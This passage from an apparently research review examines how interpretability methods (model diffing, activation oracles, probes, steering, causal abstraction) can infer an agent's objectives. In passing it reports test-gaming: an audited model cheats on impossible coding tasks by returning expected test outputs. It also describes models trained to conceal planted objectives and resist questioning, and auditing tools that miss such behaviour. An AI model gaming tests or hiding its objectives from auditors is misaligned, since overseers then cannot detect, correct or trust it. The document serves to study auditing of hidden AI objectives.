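Planted objectives probably leave clearer traces than unplanned ones. Researchers add them in a short burst of training on a narrow subject, and Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues point to evidence that such training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* takes advantage of this by subtracting the original model's weights from the trained model's and keeping only the strongest direction in the difference, where the planted behaviour is concentrated. An objective that emerged gradually over months of varied training might be spread more widely, and there might be no earlier version of the model without it.

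Mixing ordinary conversations into the training data should make the traces less obvious. Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on some models, including those with the secret word, whose secret-keeping training was 90% ordinary chat. The oracles' 21% on these models is therefore somewhat better evidence than the same result would be on a model trained only on its secret.

Planted objectives may in one respect be harder to find than unplanned ones, because researchers train these models to withstand questioning. A model with an unplanned objective may have had no such training and may reveal the objective when asked. A capable model that chose to hide its objective could be harder to audit than either. In *AuditBench*, tools that examine a model's internals did worst on the models trained most strongly not to confess, so the results give no reason to assume that such tools would make up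 for this difficulty.

The internal tools also recover information that is less specific than a plan. An oracle may name a secret word or the subject of a model's training, such as risky financial advice. One model in *AuditBench* cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which are closely related to the cheating but reflected only the topic, not what the model does with it. The agent then asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

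Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their descriptions, too, report what an activation encodes and cannot reveal the algorithm a model runs. If Marks and colleagues' model does aim for a high score, it might compare possible responses by how a reward model would rate them, or it might just have learned to add chocolate to recipes. A description that mentions "known reward model biases" is consistent with either possibility. To tell them apart, researchers would need something closer to what they have for the Sokoban agent, where they can watch candidate routes form and see which one the agent chooses.

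## What the cases can and cannot identify

Researchers can follow the Sokoban agent's choices more closely than those of any other network discussed here, but they can't tell whether its objective is to put the boxes on the targets or to end the game. A similar doubt remains in every other case.

| Case | What researchers read | Source of the labels | Did intervention work? | Did it hold outside training conditions? | Objectives that still fit |
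|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze network | Position of the cheese | Inspection by eye | Partly: the mouse often went to an empty square | Yes, though the mouse often ignored distant cheese | Reaching cheese it can detect, or weighing cheese against the corner |
| Sokoban agent | Routes of the boxes and the agent | The agent's later moves, and inspection of channels | Yes: it took a longer route and still finished | With extra boxes, but not on very large boards | Placing boxes, finishing the level or ending the game |
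| Leela's chess network | Winning line, and preferred move at each layer | Puzzle solutions | Yes: edits changed the chosen move | The line often survived in unusual puzzles, but the move did not | Winning, or predicting the search |
| GPT-OSS-20B on a text grid | Map and next moves | The real grid and the agent's later moves | Rarely | Unclear: the training data are not public | Reaching the goal, or fetching the key first |
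| Claude 3.5 Haiku's rhymes | Planned last word | Texts that activate each feature | Yes, in 70% of poems | Unclear, as the training data are not public | Rhyming, pleasing the reader or predicting text |
| Value neurons | Chance of a correct answer | Answer keys | Zeroing ruined solutions, but steering is untested | Related models share some of the neurons | Being right, or any aim that needs the right answer |
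| Gemma's preference vector | How much the model favours a task | The model's choices | Yes, but not in a small pilot on Qwen | On new topics, and partly under new personas | Preventing harm, being a helpful assistant or pleasing raters |
| Haiku with a planted objective | Knowledge of reward models' biases | A copy of the model that describes activations | Untested on this model | In a Llama copy, the behaviour extended to held-out biases | Scoring highly, or repeating learned habits |

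In most of these cases, the interventions worked at least partly but didn't show which objective the agent had, because researchers edited representations that all the remaining candidate objectives would use. Probes also can't distinguish between objectives that fit their labels equally well.

All the candidate objectives may also be wrong. Mini and colleagues note that in some mazes the mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the top-right corner, which are the only two goals they consider.

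### Beliefs, means and forecasts

An agent can bring about what it wants without intending to. In an example that Ward and colleagues take from the philosophical literature, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but not intentionally, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. An observer would need to know both his wish and his belief to work this out.

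Most of the edits described so far changed only something like a belief, so they show that the agent uses the edited information when acting on a motive, but not how strong that motive is.

Belief edits could still help separate means from ends. Suppose a robot fetches a key to open a cupboard that contains a cup. It should lose interest in the key if it comes to believe that the cup is already on the table, but it should still want the cup if it comes to believe that it already has the key. This asymmetry would show that the key is the means. Ward and colleagues' intention test counts both getting the key and getting the cup as intended, so it doesn't make this distinction by itself.

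The useless key in the text grid provides a behavioural version of this test. GPT-OSS-20B still sometimes fetched the key when there was no door to open. Arghal and colleagues report that when two routes were equally short, putting a key on one of them lowered the success rate from 75.5% to 71.4%. The key therefore seems to attract the agent even when it doesn't help the agent reach the goal, although a habit of fetching keys would have the same effect.

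An agent may also have several goals. Ward and colleagues describe Alice, who gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction, but would not give for any one of these benefits alone. If she were guaranteed the deduction whether or not she gave, she might still give, even though the deduction is one of her reasons. An experimenter who guarantees one outcome at a time could therefore miss part of an agent's objective.

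When an agent represents a forecast of success, researchers need to know whether its choices depend on that forecast. Setting the relevant neurons to zero is a poor test, as a small experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) illustrates. Yavuz asked a small Qwen model about capital cities and zeroed 12 neurons chosen for their effect. This cut the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The 12 neurons' values were nearly constant across questions, so zeroing them removed something the model always needs rather than information about a particular city.

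Researchers could run the same control on the value neurons by copying in their activations from a different mathematics problem. If the model still solved about as many problems, the damage from zeroing would provide little evidence about the forecast. If accuracy dropped, that would suggest the model relies on how these activations vary between problems, though they might carry information other than the forecast.

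Even an accurate signal may not affect the final choice, as the cases of the CoinRun critic and Leela's middle layers showed. To show that a signal expresses an objective, researchers have to trace its effect to the action.

### Copies that an edit misses

When an edit fails, the network may not use the edited part, or it may have another copy of the same information. Such copies may explain why Gemma could still choose without the preference vector, and why real cheese attracted the mouse more reliably than edits to the known cheese channels.

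Yavuz measured this kind of redundancy in three small language models, using questions that take two steps to answer. One asks for the villain in the story of the main character of *The Lion King*, so the model has to get from the film to Simba and then to Scar. Copying 12 neurons' values from a question about the main character often changed the answer from Scar to Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone.

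A successful edit doesn't identify a unique direction in the activations either. Suppose a small change $v$ at one layer alters the output by approximately $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ describes the effect of the later layers. If some other vector $v_0$ has no effect, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then

$$J(v+v_0)=Jv$$

and the two steering vectors $v$ and $v+v_0$ produce the same output. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) derives this ambiguity for a linear approximation of the network. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found something similar in practice: vectors trained with different kinds of prompts pointed in distinct directions but worked about equally well. A vector that makes Gemma prefer a task may therefore differ from whatever Gemma normally uses to represent its preference.

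### Whether an explanation of the internals is unique

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check a huge number of possible explanations. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network that link its inputs to its output, that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, they could interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates in 535.8 consistent ways.

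They also took two algorithms for computing XOR and searched for parts of the network that might carry out each algorithm's steps. They tested each part by patching and found 159 mappings from steps to parts, including some for each algorithm, for which the output always changed as expected from the algorithm.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, which suggests that networks trained on more tasks may have fewer rival explanations. These results depend on what counts as an explanation. Méloux and colleagues considered only logic gates, and XOR has only four input combinations on which explanations could disagree.

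Larger networks have similar ambiguities. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two circuits in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that each performed a task about names with 100% accuracy. The circuits shared only 96 of their combined 2,351 connections. The search penalised overlap and ran each circuit with all other connections set to zero. The result shows that GPT-2 contains two parts that can each do the task alone, but is weaker evidence that the full model normally relies on both.

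Circuits in different places may also do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence of tokens from five language models, using tokens that ranged from rare to common. The circuits looked different, but connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. The method did detect a real difference in small networks trained to follow two separate rules. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so researchers have to test for interchangeability in each case. When inferring an objective, whether two circuits that steer the mouse towards cheese use different neurons matters much less than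 whether one of them would steer it towards other yellow objects.

A more general result concerns causal abstraction, a theory of when a network implements an algorithm. Roughly, there must be a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables under which intervening on either has the same effect. Researchers usually allow only linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allowed any reversible map within each layer. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that meets five conditions:

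- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that copy in values from other inputs. Since each layer still contains all the information about the input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute the algorithm's variables from that layer even if the network never computes them. The map can also make an intervention produce whatever output the algorithm predicts.

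In experiments, Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm to randomly initialised language models that couldn't do the task. With a powerful enough map, the algorithm's predictions agreed with the models' outputs under interventions 100% of the time. Linear maps came close to perfect agreement only in the fully trained model. The powerful maps failed when tested on names that were not in the maps' training data.

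Suppose a robot has only been in kitchens where every cup is red and nothing else is. The objectives "go to the cup" and "go to the red thing" lead to the same moves in those kitchens. If the robot meets the five conditions and researchers allow any map, its network implements the algorithms for both. Its activations then provide no more evidence about which objective it follows than its behaviour does.

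Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and are inclined to accept the permissive definition of implementation, but they reply that a good explanation must also predict what a system will do in new cases. Suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, such as both pairs matching. The explanation that the child has learned a general method for comparing relations predicts that the child will also succeed with pairs of arrows, so it is too broad if the child fails.

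For the robot, this reply means fitting each map in the original kitchens, then testing it, unchanged, in kitchens with blue cups and red balls. A map tailored to red cups should fail there. Geiger and colleagues also partly defend linear maps by arguing that a network is more likely to handle new inputs correctly if it stores a variable in a form that its later layers can easily use. This is a reason to expect linear maps to work often, but it doesn't prove that every objective has a linear representation.

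### A planner and a reward inside the network

The theorem also means that the problem Armstrong and Mindermann found in behaviour arises for internal representations. With an unrestricted map, the same network could implement a planner that seeks G, one that minimises the opposite reward, and one that ignores its reward.

Restricting the map makes it possible to rule out the planner that ignores the robot's scores by editing those scores. The reversed pair remains, but it only restates the same facts, since choosing the option with the highest score $h$ is the same as choosing the one with the lowest $-h$. If $h$ is higher for routes that lead to the cup, the robot is trying to reach the cup under both descriptions.

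It is harder to decide which parts of a score belong to the objective. Suppose the robot chooses the option $a$ with the highest

$$s(a)=v(a)+b(a)$$

where $v$ depends on where the option leads and $b$ is higher for familiar moves. The robot might want familiarity, in which case both terms belong to its reward. Or it might want only the outcome measured by $v$, and have a planner biased towards familiar moves. The two descriptions involve the same numbers and the same addition, so a complete record of this one choice wouldn't tell them apart.

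Longer plans might show whether familiarity is part of the robot's objective or a bias of its planner. If it is part of the objective, the robot should sometimes make an unfamiliar move now to reach a place where its later moves will be familiar. The network's value for the first move should then include the value of those later moves. If $b$ affects only the move the robot is about to make, it looks more like a bias of the planner. This test wouldn't work for an agent that plans only one move ahead.

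The Sokoban agent's preference for short routes and Leela's avoidance of sacrifices raise the same question. An agent may also have no separate score that represents its objective. The Sokoban agent's objective may lie partly in the filters that start routes at boxes and targets, and partly in the competition that determines which route survives.

### Changing belief and motive together

A two-by-two experiment could separate an agent's belief about an object from its desire for that object. Suppose a robot stands at a junction with a ball straight ahead. A cup is at the end of either the left or the right passage, and the other passage is empty. One edit changes where the robot believes the cup is, and another changes how strongly it wants the cup.

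The numbers in this example are invented. The ball is worth 4 to the robot, an empty passage is worth 0, and the cup is worth 2 before the attraction edit and 6 after it. The robot chooses each option with probability proportional to $e^{s}$, where $s$ is what it expects the option to be worth.

| | Cup worth 2 | Cup worth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Believes the cup is on the left** | Left 11.7%, right 1.6%, ahead 86.7% | Left 87.9%, right 0.2%, ahead 11.9% |
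| **Believes the cup is on the right** | Left 1.6%, right 11.7%, ahead 86.7% | Left 0.2%, right 87.9%, ahead 11.9% |

When the cup is worth 2, the robot usually goes to the ball whatever it believes. A researcher who ran only this half of the experiment might conclude that the belief edit had failed. When the cup is worth 6, the same edit sends the robot down the other passage. A similar reason may explain why the maze mouse ignored edits that placed imaginary cheese far from the corner.

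The attraction edit should make the robot more likely to go wherever it believes the cup is. Suppose the edit actually adds 4 to the left passage regardless of that belief. When the robot believes the cup is on the left, it would turn left 87.9% of the time, exactly as if the cup had become more attractive. Testing both beliefs would reveal the difference, because when the robot believes the cup is on the right, it would turn left 46.8% of the time and right only 6.3% of the time, whereas a more attractive cup would make it turn right 87.9% of the time.

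The experiment can't tell whether the robot came to value the cup more or became more certain that it was there. If the robot thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the passage contains a cup worth 6, the passage is worth 2 to it. Making the robot certain of the cup raises this to 6, so all four sets of probabilities would be the same under either explanation. Researchers could test which is right by using a corridor where the cup might block the way to the ball. A robot that had become more certain of the cup should be more likely to take a detour, while one that liked the cup more would have no new reason to avoid it and might even drive towards it.

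Hidden copies would weaken the result but not necessarily hide it. If the attraction edit reached only some of the copies and raised the cup's worth to 4, the robot would choose the cup and the ball 49.5% of the time each, but its choice of passage would still follow its belief about the cup.

In a real network, researchers would need to test many layouts, because Braun notes that steering works on average for many behaviours but can have no effect, or the opposite effect, on particular examples. For a language model that reasons before it acts, they would also need repeated runs. Arghal and colleagues found that by the end of the reasoning, the model gives its chosen move a probability close to 1, so they estimated its uncertainty from how often it made each move.

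Gilg and colleagues came close to an attraction edit when they steered Gemma under different personas, but they raised the score of one task. An attraction edit would have to raise the appeal of a kind of outcome, such as preventing harm, wherever it appeared.

### Comparing the limits with those of inverse reinforcement learning

It is hard to distinguish objectives that lead to the same choices in every situation tested, whether by inverse reinforcement learning or by studying activations. Researchers have to think of a situation where the choices would differ, or find a difference inside the network that would cause them to differ. Both methods also depend on assumptions about how the agent makes decisions, such as what discount factor it uses.

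Both can also produce an explanation when there is no objective. Cao and colleagues' formula gives a reward function for any policy that takes every action sometimes, including the policy of an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) similarly shows that a simple probe of an untrained language model's internal representations can predict better than chance whether film reviews are positive. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans detected apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Researchers already compare probe results with those from untrained networks, and the same comparison would help with inferred rewards.

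Access to internals can remove some limits of behavioural evidence. Reading the robot's values would distinguish between the two rewards in the corridor, provided the robot uses those values to choose its actions. Researchers can also see options that an agent considers and rejects, as they did in the Sokoban and chess networks. They can change a belief directly, without building a situation that would mislead the agent. They can also test whether the planner uses a score, rather than assume that it does.

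But studying activations has problems that inverse reinforcement learning doesn't. An observer can see that a robot turned left but has to decide what an activation represents, and a flexible enough mapping can make it represent almost anything. Editing activations may put a network into states that never occur in normal use. The tools can also add information that wasn't in the activations, as may have happened when a copy of Haiku trained on the Oxford documents described the audited model's activations.

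A network may contain two real mechanisms that each produce the same behaviour, whereas researchers often suppose that at most one of two reward functions that explain the same behaviour is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls such redundancy overdetermination and recommends richer interventions as the main remedy, whereas restricting the permitted explanations helps more when the data don't distinguish between them. If two circuits can each send the mouse to the cheese, disabling either one alone may change nothing. Researchers would have to disable each separately and then both together, and check each time whether the mouse still goes there.
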